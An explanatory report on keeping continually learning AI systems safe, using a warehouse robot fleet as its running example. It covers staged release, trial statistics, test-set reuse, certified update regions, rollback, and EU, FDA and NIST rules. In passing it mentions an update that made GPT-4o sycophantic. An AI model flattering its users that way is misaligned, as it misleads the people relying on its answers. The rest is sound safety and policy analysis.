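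A hundred fast robots might block each other at crossings, even if two fast ones among 98 slower ones always find the crossings clear. Engineers can therefore extend the release to 10 robots, then 50, then all 100, and wait a day at each step. The update then takes three days to reach the whole fleet, during which a five-hour cycle like Cursor's would produce 14 more checkpoints.

Engineers can avoid this pile-up by releasing less often than the system learns. For example, training could continue all week while only one checkpoint goes through the full process. The robots then improve more slowly, and the learner has to train on data from an older policy. The robots in Learning While Deploying improved quickly partly because new policies reached all of them within about a minute, which leaves no time for a staged release.

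### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose a harm has probability p in each trial. The chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still gives at least a 5% chance of a clean record satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a harmful event, engineers can be 95% confident that the rate of such events is below about 3/n. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000 trials without a harmful event. If one occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and they need about 47,000 trials in total.

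A single robot takes nine days to make 30,000 picks, so it makes only about 700 between updates five hours apart. If it has no collisions in those 700 picks, that shows only that the collision rate is below about 1 in 230. A hundred robots sharing a policy can make 30,000 picks in just over two hours, but they need nine days to show that collisions happen less than once in a million picks. During those nine days, people work around robots whose policy nobody has yet shown to be that safe.

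Testing dangerous situations directly can save a lot of time. Suppose the robot hits people only when they step out from behind a shelf, and someone does this once in 1,000 picks. To keep collisions below one in a million picks, the robot has to hit fewer than 1 in 1,000 of those people. Engineers could show this with 3,000 trials without a collision, using a moving dummy, instead of 3 million ordinary picks. But they first have to know which situations are dangerous, and they have to vary the trials, because repeating the same movement 3,000 times gives little evidence about other movements.

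*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) warns against releasing a model just because a test found no statistically significant decline. A test of only 100 picks will rarely detect a rise in the drop rate from 2% to 4%, so this rule would usually let the bad update through. A safer rule is to release an update only if there is evidence that any decline is within a set tolerance for each important group of cases, and otherwise to keep the current model.

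### Why a test set wears out

Engineers who use the same test set for every update gradually fit the system to it, even if they never train on it. They keep the updates that score well, and some of those scored well only by chance.

*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) simulated a developer updating medical software. The developer started with the best possible model and proposed 50 changes, all of them bad. Each change was tested on the same 100 cases, with a 10% limit on the chance of wrongly approving it, and the developer used whether it passed to choose the next one. In 75% of runs, at least one bad change passed. By the end, the test indicated that the model's AUC had risen by at least 0.02, when it had actually fallen by 0.025 on average. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with a condition above a random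 patient without it.

The simulated developer was trying to exploit the test, so 75% is a bad case rather than a typical one. An automatic learner that keeps every update that passes the test could have a similar effect without anyone intending it.

One remedy is to reveal only whether each update passed and to demand stronger evidence each time. For 15 tests, the simplest version divides the permitted error rate by 32,767, because the possible sequences of verdicts could lead a developer to propose any of 2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767 updates. Feng and Pennello's team developed less strict methods, which reuse part of the permitted error rate after each approval and account for how similar successive versions are. In a simulation where most changes helped, their best method approved 5.5 of 15 updates on average, compared with 2 for the simplest version.

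Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, measured how often updates to prediction models, including clinical ones, only appear to improve them. When every update that scored higher on validation data was accepted, between 12.5% and 25.6% of the accepted updates matched or underperformed the old model on separate data. Among updates that gained half a percentage point or less, the share was 38–64%.

Sunaryono's alternative divides the data into three parts, chooses an update using two of them and tests it on the third, then rotates the parts. It accepts the update only if a cautious estimate of the gain exceeds a fixed minimum. This reduced false improvements to at most 1.7% of accepted updates. But even at a rate of 1%, a system that updated every five hours and accepted all 1,750 updates in a year would accept about 17 false improvements.

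A system that updates indefinitely needs a limit on its total risk. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) gives update number r a shrinking share of a lifetime budget for validation errors:

share = 6 × budget / (π² × r²)

The shares never add up to more than the budget, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6. With a budget of 5%, the first update gets 3% and the 1,750th gets about one in 100 million. Even so, the number of clean trials needed to show a harm rate below 1 in 10,000 rises only from about 35,000 for the first update to 184,000 for the 1,750th. The method tests each update on newly simulated data, which is easy to generate for software that analyses data. A robot would need 184,000 new picks, or would have to rely on its digital twin.

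### When each update is only slightly worse

Quality can also decline even when every test result is correct. Companies often accept an update that is slightly worse in one respect because it is better in another, and these small losses can add up. Researchers who study drug trials call this bio-creep. After a series of new drugs, each "not much worse" than the one before, the latest may be much worse than the first.

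*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated the problem for diagnostic software. The software's sensitivity (the share of sick people it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy people it clears) both started at about 0.79. Each proposed update lowered one measure by 0.025 and raised the other by 0.0125, and the measure that fell alternated from one update to the next. To pass, an update had to raise one measure without lowering the other by more than 0.05.

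When the rule compared each update only with the last approved version, about nine updates passed, and both measures fell to about 0.72. When the rule required each update to pass against every previously approved version, with limits on the total error, both measures stayed at about 0.78.

Comparing each update only with the original version is not enough either. In a second simulation, the proposed models improved for a while, then alternately got worse and better. A rule based on that comparison let the software lose much of what it had gained, and both measures ended at 0.75. The stricter rule kept them at 0.80.

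These protections assume that the patients stay much the same. When the ranking of the models kept changing, the stricter rule averaged 0.69, slightly worse than the 0.71 from never updating. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) addresses this harder problem. The problem matters a great deal for learning robots, since a changing environment is the main reason to let them learn.

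### Learning only inside a certified region

Engineers could avoid some retesting by proving in advance that a range of models is safe. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) find a region of parameter values in which every model meets a requirement, then restrict training to that region.

For example, suppose the robot travels at a metres per second in an empty aisle and at a − b near people, where it must not exceed 0.5 metres per second. It starts with a = 1.5 and b = 1.2. If a may vary from 1.4 to 1.6 and b from 1.1 to 1.3, the robot's highest speed near people is 1.6 − 1.1 = 0.5, so every allowed combination is safe, whatever the training data contain. When night-shift training would raise a to 2.0, software limits it to 1.6. With b still at 1.2, the robot passes people at 0.4 metres per second. However, its speed in an empty aisle rises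 by only 0.1 metres per second at night, instead of 0.5.

For a neural network, the method gives each parameter a range and passes these ranges through the layers to calculate the worst possible output. It then searches for the largest region of parameter values whose worst output is still acceptable. The ranges grow looser with each layer, so in a deep network the early layers may have almost no room to change within the limits of the proof.

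The team tested this on small problems. A network with two convolutional layers learned to recognise handwritten digits, two at a time. For photographs, they used a larger network and trained only its final layer after the first task. They also trained single layers on top of frozen language models to classify hate speech and the sentiment of text in several languages. The method was generally competitive with standard ways to prevent forgetting, and it also guaranteed a minimum accuracy on earlier tasks.

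A large region is useful only if it includes the changes the system needs. In one digit test, accuracy on the new task was 20%. It rose to 73% when the researchers froze 82.5% of the parameters, using a little data from that task to choose which ones could change. Similarly, if b were fixed at 1.2 in the speed rule, the value of a could safely rise to 1.7.

The guarantee covers average performance on data like the examples used to check it. For 95% confidence with N examples, the worst error rate measured in the region must be below the limit by at least

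√(ln 20 / (2N))

With 10,000 examples, this margin is 1.2 percentage points, which is fine for accuracy. Guaranteeing a harm rate below 1 in 10,000 with the same formula would require about 150 million examples with no errors. The 3/n rule requires only 30,000 new examples, provided that no policy in the region fails on any of them.

### SafeAdapt's frozen lake

*SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) extends the idea to reinforcement learning. Engineers list every situation in which some action is unsafe and mark the unsafe actions. Software then finds a region of parameter values where the policy's most likely action is safe in every listed situation. After each training step, the software moves any parameter that has left the region back to its edge.

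To certify a situation with M safe actions, the method requires their combined probability to exceed M/(1 + M). With two safe actions, for example, the threshold is 2/3, so at least one safe action has a probability above 1/3 and the unsafe actions together have less than 1/3. The most likely action is therefore safe.

In one test, a simulated agent learned to cross a frozen lake on a 4×4 grid without falling into holes, then learned a second map with the holes in different places. The table gives averages over ten runs, measured after the agent had learned the second map. Elastic weight consolidation, which Alssum and colleagues also tested, penalizes changes to important parameters.

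| Method | Dangerous situations handled safely on the old map | Safe journeys on the old map | Success on the new map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88% | 10% | 100% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 94% | 60% | 100% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 100% |

All three methods mastered the new map, but two of them had become unsafe on the old one, so a release test that checked only the new map would have passed all three.

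Keeping the agent safe did not always preserve its skill. In a second game, the agent collected apples on a 5×5 grid and had to avoid poisoned ones. SafeAdapt kept it safe in every dangerous situation on the old map, but the agent's reward there fell from 1.96 to 0.91.

SafeAdapt's proof depends on four assumptions. The first is that engineers can list every dangerous situation, but a warehouse robot's cameras can produce far too many different images to list. Each dangerous situation must also have at least one safe action, and the starting policy must already meet the probability threshold. Finally, the agent must always take its most likely action, so it can't explore randomly while relying on the guarantee. The proof covers only the dangers on the old map, so the agent could still fall into a new hole.

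### When a safety claim needs renewing

In their survey of 163 works on the safety of world models, Wang and colleagues treat a safety claim as incomplete unless it states the system's version and operating conditions. By this standard, a claim about one version may not hold after an update.

The warehouse operator can sort the claims by what they depend on. The runtime safeguard's braking limit doesn't depend on the policy, so it normally still holds after an update. The 2% drop rate needs new evidence, and so does the claim that the robot slows down near people, unless a proof shows that the update can't have changed that behavior. The braking limit also needs another check if the robot has learned to carry heavier boxes, because extra weight can lengthen its stopping distance.

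Software could rerun the tests and renew the claims automatically, but there is little evidence about how well this would work in practice. Provably Safe Model Updates and SafeAdapt come close to this for individual properties, but neither team tested its method on a physical robot. Wang and colleagues note that few studies trace the whole path from a world model's prediction to its consequences. They list regressions after updates and successful rollbacks among the evidence needed to show that a system stays safe over time.

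### One fault in every robot

Suppose each of the hundred robots has a 1% chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, about one robot fails on a typical day and the others can cover for it. If a fault in the shared policy makes them all fail together, the average number of failures is the same, but on one day in a hundred the warehouse has no working robots. If the fault makes them drive too fast instead of stopping, it endangers people in every aisle at once.

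Ordinary software has already failed in this way. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew the update within about 80 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the crashed machines by hand.

Staged release limits the damage from faults that appear quickly. It protects less against faults with a delayed trigger, such as a policy that misjudges a reflective tape the supplier starts using in December, when every robot already has the update. The operator could keep ten robots on an earlier checkpoint so that some might continue working. These robots would also provide a comparison when the drop rate changes. However, versions derived from the same original model may share its older flaws.

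### What rollback cannot restore

A rollback has to restore more than the network's parameters. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* defines a version as the complete set of model, instructions, tools, code and thresholds. If the warehouse restores an old policy but keeps the new alarm thresholds, it runs a combination nobody has tested. Engineers should save the whole set as one unit and practise restoring it before an emergency.

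Even a perfect rollback can't undo physical harm, such as a crushed box or an injured worker. People may also have changed their behaviour in response to the update. Suppose the new policy made robots stop two metres from people, and workers got used to walking close to them. If the old policy makes robots stop only half a metre away, restoring it may endanger workers until somebody warns them.

After a rollback, the next update may learn the same behaviour again if the training data still contains recordings of the faulty policy, along with any rewards recorded for its dangerous turns. To prevent this, engineers need to label every recording with the policy version that produced it, pause training during a rollback and remove or correct the affected data. They also need to inspect any later checkpoints trained on that data.

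Finally, the old policy may no longer suit the warehouse. If its drop rate rises by 0.1 percentage points a month as conditions change, a policy that dropped 2% of boxes three months ago would now drop 2.3%. That may still be much better than the faulty update, but if the owner has since introduced a new kind of crate, the old policy may be unable to lift it. Engineers can prepare by regularly running the old policy on current tests. If it starts to fail, they need a newer fallback or a way to stop the robots safely while people take over.

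## What do laws and regulators require?

Some products need approval from a regulator or an outside assessor. The approval can cover one version of a system, a permitted range of changes, or the company's process for making changes. Suppose the hundred warehouse robots now update every hour, or 8,760 times a year. If each version needs outside approval, the robots can't update that often. If the approval covers a range or a process, they can, but nobody outside the company examines most of the versions that people work beside.

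As of December 2026, approval still usually covers only one version of a system. The main exceptions are US rules for medical devices and the European Union's AI Act, which let the original approval cover some changes that the manufacturer specifies in advance.

### Learning systems under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, decides who gets credit or forms part of a medical device. Three of its articles matter most for systems that keep learning.

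Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence the data it learns from later. Suppose 3 of a lender's first 10 borrowers from one district default, and its software stops lending there. The software then gets no new repayment data from the district, so its estimate of the default rate stays at 30% even if the true rate is 5%. The lender could fix this by approving a few applicants from the district at random, which is a form of exploration.

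Under Article 43, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements, after any substantial modification. If the system continues to learn, a change doesn't count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the documents for the first assessment. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) notes that the meaning of "substantial modification" remains ambiguous. How precise the description has to be is also unclear. A description such as "the system will become more accurate" would permit almost any change, but a provider can't list the new parameter values before the system has learned them.

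Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life. The Act's preamble, as published by the Future of Life Institute, describes this monitoring as key to dealing with risks from systems that continue to learn.

High-risk systems do not have to meet these requirements yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The postponement covers Article 15 and the definition of a high-risk system. Articles 43 and 72 were not themselves postponed, but they depend on that definition, so in practice all three articles will apply from the same dates.

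| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The EU's new Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk requirements for listed uses, such as hiring and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk requirements for AI in products such as medical devices, and similar requirements for machinery |

The European Commission also has to publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a template, by 2 September 2027, which leaves the first providers three months to use it.

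A system already on sale when the requirements start has to meet them only if its design later changes significantly. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The exemption doesn't mention learning. The provider of a hiring system sold in November 2027 could therefore argue that the exemption still applied after learning had changed the system a great deal, if nobody had edited its design.

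Most coding assistants and chatbots are not high-risk systems, so these three articles would not cover an update like the one that made GPT-4o sycophantic. The Act has separate rules for the general-purpose models behind these products.

### Machines that change their own behaviour

The three articles don't apply directly to the warehouse robot either, because the 2026 amendment moved machinery into a group of products to which only a few parts of the AI Act apply. Instead, the Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the Act's rules on feedback loops, quality management, logs, monitoring and serious incidents. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. Article 43 is not among the rules they must reflect, so its exemption for changes determined in advance does not automatically carry over to robots.

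The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces a 2006 directive. It was due to start on 14 January 2027, but IBF Solutions, a machine safety consultancy, reports that a correction moved the date to 20 January.

Unlike the old directive, the regulation addresses machines with "self-evolving behaviour". In their risk assessment, manufacturers must include hazards they can foresee from the way the machine is meant to evolve. They also set limits on the safety functions, and the machine may not change its own settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while learning. A self-evolving control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times.

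A digital change counts as a substantial modification only if the manufacturer did not plan it and it makes the machine dangerous enough to need certain new protective measures. This is similar to the exemption in Article 43. An hourly update that stays within planned limits would probably not require a new assessment.

Manufacturers assess most machines themselves, but an independent body must do the assessment if a safety function relies on self-evolving machine learning. For example, a robot that learns its own braking distance needs an outside assessor. A robot that learns how to grip boxes while a fixed safeguard controls its brakes may not need one, because its learning doesn't perform a safety function.

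The 2026 amendment to the AI Act makes a similar distinction (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). AI used only for purposes such as performance or convenience is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Whether a grip policy is a safety component could therefore depend on whether a dropped crate could land on somebody. These rules give manufacturers a good reason to exclude learning from safety functions.

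Bodies that assess high-risk AI under the Act must also state which kinds of system they are competent to examine, and the amendment creates a separate code for "AI systems that learn from their environment". The amendment also lets EU countries permit tests of machinery in real-world conditions under a plan agreed with the authorities. Such tests could provide some of the missing evidence about robots that explore while people are nearby.

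In the US, no federal agency approves warehouse robots before sale. Employers have a general duty to protect their workers, whatever version of the software a robot runs.

### The FDA's change control plans

Medical regulators have dealt with learning software for longer. In the US, a change that could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of a medical device normally requires a new application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A 2022 law lets the FDA authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device, so the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again.

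The current guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), asks for three parts:

- a description of each planned change
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing the changes
- an assessment of their benefits and risks.

Suppose a hospital uses software that warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The plan might allow the manufacturer to retrain the software on data from new patients to reduce false alarms, as long as it still detects at least 90% of cases in an independent test. A new version that detects 92% and raises fewer false alarms can go straight into use, while one that detects 88% fails the protocol. If the plan's description covers only adults, a version for children is outside the plan, however well it performs.

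FDA staff explained in a webinar on the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), an earlier version of the guidance, that the plan is optional and belongs to the version of the device authorised with it. If the manufacturer makes a significant change that the plan doesn't cover, it has to apply again and re-establish the plan for the modified device. The impact assessment must also consider the changes together, which matters because small losses can add up.

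The earlier guidance, reproduced in Innolitics' *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024), says test data should generally come from several sites that did not supply the training data. This makes it harder for a device to pass just because it has adapted to one hospital. Healthcare Dive reports that manufacturers should also state whether all devices will receive the same changes or the changes will differ by clinic or patient. If the changes differ, a single test can't cover every version in use.

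### Do any authorised devices learn continuously?

A plan can include automatic updates. StarFish Medical, a medical device developer, confirms that the 2025 guidance covers "continuous learning" as well as updates that people supervise. By June 2026, the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices that use machine learning, but Afdideh and colleagues describe marketed devices as generally locked. *From image biomarkers to treatment decisions*, a review of AI in cancer care, likewise finds that most deployed medical AI remains effectively locked. Neither source rules out exceptions, but continuous learning appears to be rare, if it occurs at all.

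European medical device law has no equivalent of the FDA's plan. *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR* reports that the law has no explicit provision for approving algorithms that learn after deployment, and that this may lead manufacturers to freeze them.

China does not allow medical devices to learn while in use, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*. Manufacturers can retrain a model on new data, but they need a new approval if its performance differs from the registered version's by a statistically significant amount. Otherwise, they can manage the change themselves.

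As in release testing, a small test can easily miss a real decline in performance, so a worse version could count as a minor change. A manufacturer with a small test set may face less scrutiny than one that tests thoroughly, unless the regulator also sets a minimum sample size.

### Turning a plan into decisions

Afdideh and colleagues point out that US and EU rules leave many practical questions open, such as what measurement should trigger a rollback. Their prototype approves each new version, approves it with conditions, sends it to clinicians for review, or rejects it. It can also raise an alarm about the version already in use.

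The prototype was tested on software that predicts sepsis, using real hospital data and some deliberately altered data. The original version of the software detected 72.3% of cases. One later version detected 70.2%. This was above the 66% minimum but below the original by more than the permitted 1.5 percentage points, so the prototype sent it for clinical review. Yet the prototype approved the next version, which detected only 69.7%. An automatic process with fixed thresholds can still produce decisions that are hard to justify, so a regulator that approves a process needs to test it on example updates.

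In the last round, the researchers corrupted the data badly. The prototype rejected the new version and raised an alarm about the old one, which left no safe version to run. A change control plan should therefore cover what to do when neither version is acceptable. A hospital, for example, might go back to manual checks.

In tests on real data with batches of at least 500 patients, the drift detector detected the change to a second hospital every time and raised no false alarms on the first hospital's data. But it checks only inputs, so it would miss a change in how symptoms relate to sepsis.

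### Aircraft that are trained, then fixed

Aviation regulators distinguish between training a system before it flies and letting it learn in flight. The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) 2024 roadmap for AI safety separates "learned" systems, which stay fixed in operation, from "learning" systems, which keep changing. Guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the same year covers models that engineers train on the ground and freeze before approval, but not models that learn in flight.

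Freezing the model lets engineers keep much of the usual certification process, in which they test one design and every aircraft flies with an identical copy. If the systems learned in flight, two initially identical aircraft might respond differently to the same gust a month later, and test results from one would no longer apply to the other.

The X-15 and a later NASA rocket had controllers that adapted in flight. But both were government vehicles that did not need the certification a passenger aircraft does, and their controllers adjusted only a few settings. A neural network that retrains itself in the air would be much harder to certify.

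The European Union's 2026 amendment may eventually bring the question into aviation law. When the Commission writes aviation rules about AI safety components, it must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account, including Article 15. This does not require the Commission to permit learning in flight or to copy the Act's wording.

### What practitioners told NIST about monitoring

Lawmakers who require monitoring assume that companies know how to do it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) investigated this in NIST AI 800-4 (Rao and colleagues, March 2026), a report that sets no requirements. To prepare it, NIST held three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. The report sorts monitoring into six categories, shown here with examples from the warehouse.

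| Category | What a monitor would check on the robot |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether it still drops no more than 2% of boxes |
| Operations | Whether updates and commands arrive on time |
| Human factors | Whether workers understand what it will do next |
| Security | Whether somebody is feeding it false rewards |
| Compliance | Whether it stays within its legal limits |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether robots like it make warehouse work better or worse for people |

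Practitioners described several problems that are worse for a learning system. They lacked agreed ways to set baselines and decide how large a deviation should trigger action. Correct answers were often late, expensive or missing. One participant asked how a tighter loop between monitoring and intervention affects the monitoring of drift. That loop is very tight in a robot that learns every hour, because the results that reveal a problem may also change the robot's policy.

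The report also finds too little research on how people and AI systems influence each other. Participants wanted to know how to record changes in users' behaviour and how to keep documents current as systems change. A description of the robot's policy could be 24 versions out of date after a day of hourly updates.

NIST's *New Report* lists how often to monitor AI systems as an open question. From December 2027, European authorities will be able to demand a monitoring plan, but they may have few agreed standards for judging it.

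### Approving a version, a range or a process

The table applies each kind of approval to the robots that update every hour.

| What the regulator approves | Existing example | What the robots could do |
|---|---|---|
| One version | China's medical device rules | Collect data and train every hour, but keep running the approved version |
| A range of changes | The FDA's change control plans and Article 43 of the AI Act | Use each update that stays within the limits and passes the agreed tests |
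| A process | An FDA pilot programme that ended in 2022 | Use any update that the company's approved process accepts |

In the pilot, which began in 2017, the FDA explored whether it could assess software companies instead of reviewing each product in full. It concluded that such a system would need new legislation. A change control plan already partly applies this idea, since its protocol specifies how the company must test its changes.

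Approving a range is useful only if there is evidence that every update stays inside it. Suppose the limits for the robots include a maximum speed of 0.5 metres per second near people and no more than one collision in a million picks. A fixed safeguard can enforce the speed limit whatever the policy learns. But the fleet needs nine days without a collision to support the collision limit, and with hourly updates the policy would have changed 216 more times by then. For systems that learn this often, regulators would do better to approve limits that a safeguard enforces, or that engineers have proved for every permitted policy, than limits that have to be tested again after each update.

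Requiring approval for every version can also hurt people by delaying corrections. *A decade of review in global regulation and research* describes this problem in China and Japan, where regulators tend to approve locked algorithms and a lengthy reapplication can hold up improvements. If a flaw in the robots' policy injures one person a month and approval of the engineers' fix takes three months, three people are injured before the fix can be deployed.

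With an approved process, the fix could reach the robots within an hour, but so could a dangerous update. If one update in 1,000 is dangerous and passes the tests, the fleet receives about nine of them a year. If a third of those injure somebody before the company reverses them, that is again three injuries. The better choice depends on how often bad updates get through, which the published studies of robot fleets don't measure.

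Regulators may also miss the harm when a system gradually loses accuracy. Afdideh and colleagues cite an analysis of 943 adverse event reports on 823 medical devices with AI, from 2010 to 2023. Such a loss does not count as an adverse event, so it never appears in the database of those reports. A regulator that approves a process therefore needs regular performance data as well as accident reports.

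Even when approval applies to a specific version, some corrections could be made faster. For example, returning to an earlier approved version shouldn't need a new review, provided that version still suits the conditions. A regulator could also let a company lower a speed limit at once and review the change afterwards, but require approval before the company raises it.

### Who is liable for behaviour learned after sale?

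Approval does not settle who pays when a robot injures somebody. Under traditional product liability law, a manufacturer can often defend itself by showing that the product was not defective when sold. This defence is poorly suited to a robot that was safe on delivery but learned a dangerous movement six months later.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning. A manufacturer can't escape liability by arguing that a defect arose after sale if software updates under its control caused the defect. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

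Courts have not yet applied these rules to a learning robot, and some cases will be hard. Suppose the fleet learns to squeeze too hard because workers in one warehouse mark crushed boxes as successes. A robot in another company's warehouse then crushes a container of acid, which burns a worker. The manufacturer designed the learning method, the first warehouse supplied the bad feedback, and the second may have ignored earlier signs of crushing. The directive makes the manufacturer the most likely target of the worker's claim, but it leaves open how the three companies should divide the cost.

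Under the AI Act, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes over the legal duties of its provider. Under the 2026 amendment, the original provider generally has to give that company technical documents, information about known failures and access for testing. These rules work well if a customer deliberately retrains the system, but it is much less clear whether a customer has modified a system just by using it and giving feedback.

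An injured person also has to establish what the system did. Under the new directive, courts can order companies to disclose evidence and can presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The Machinery Regulation requires machines to keep for five years a log of the safety software versions installed after sale. If the robots' safety software changed every hour, the log would list about 43,800 versions. It may not include a copy of each one, and without the exact checkpoint and sensor readings from the time of the accident, engineers may be unable to reproduce what the robot did.
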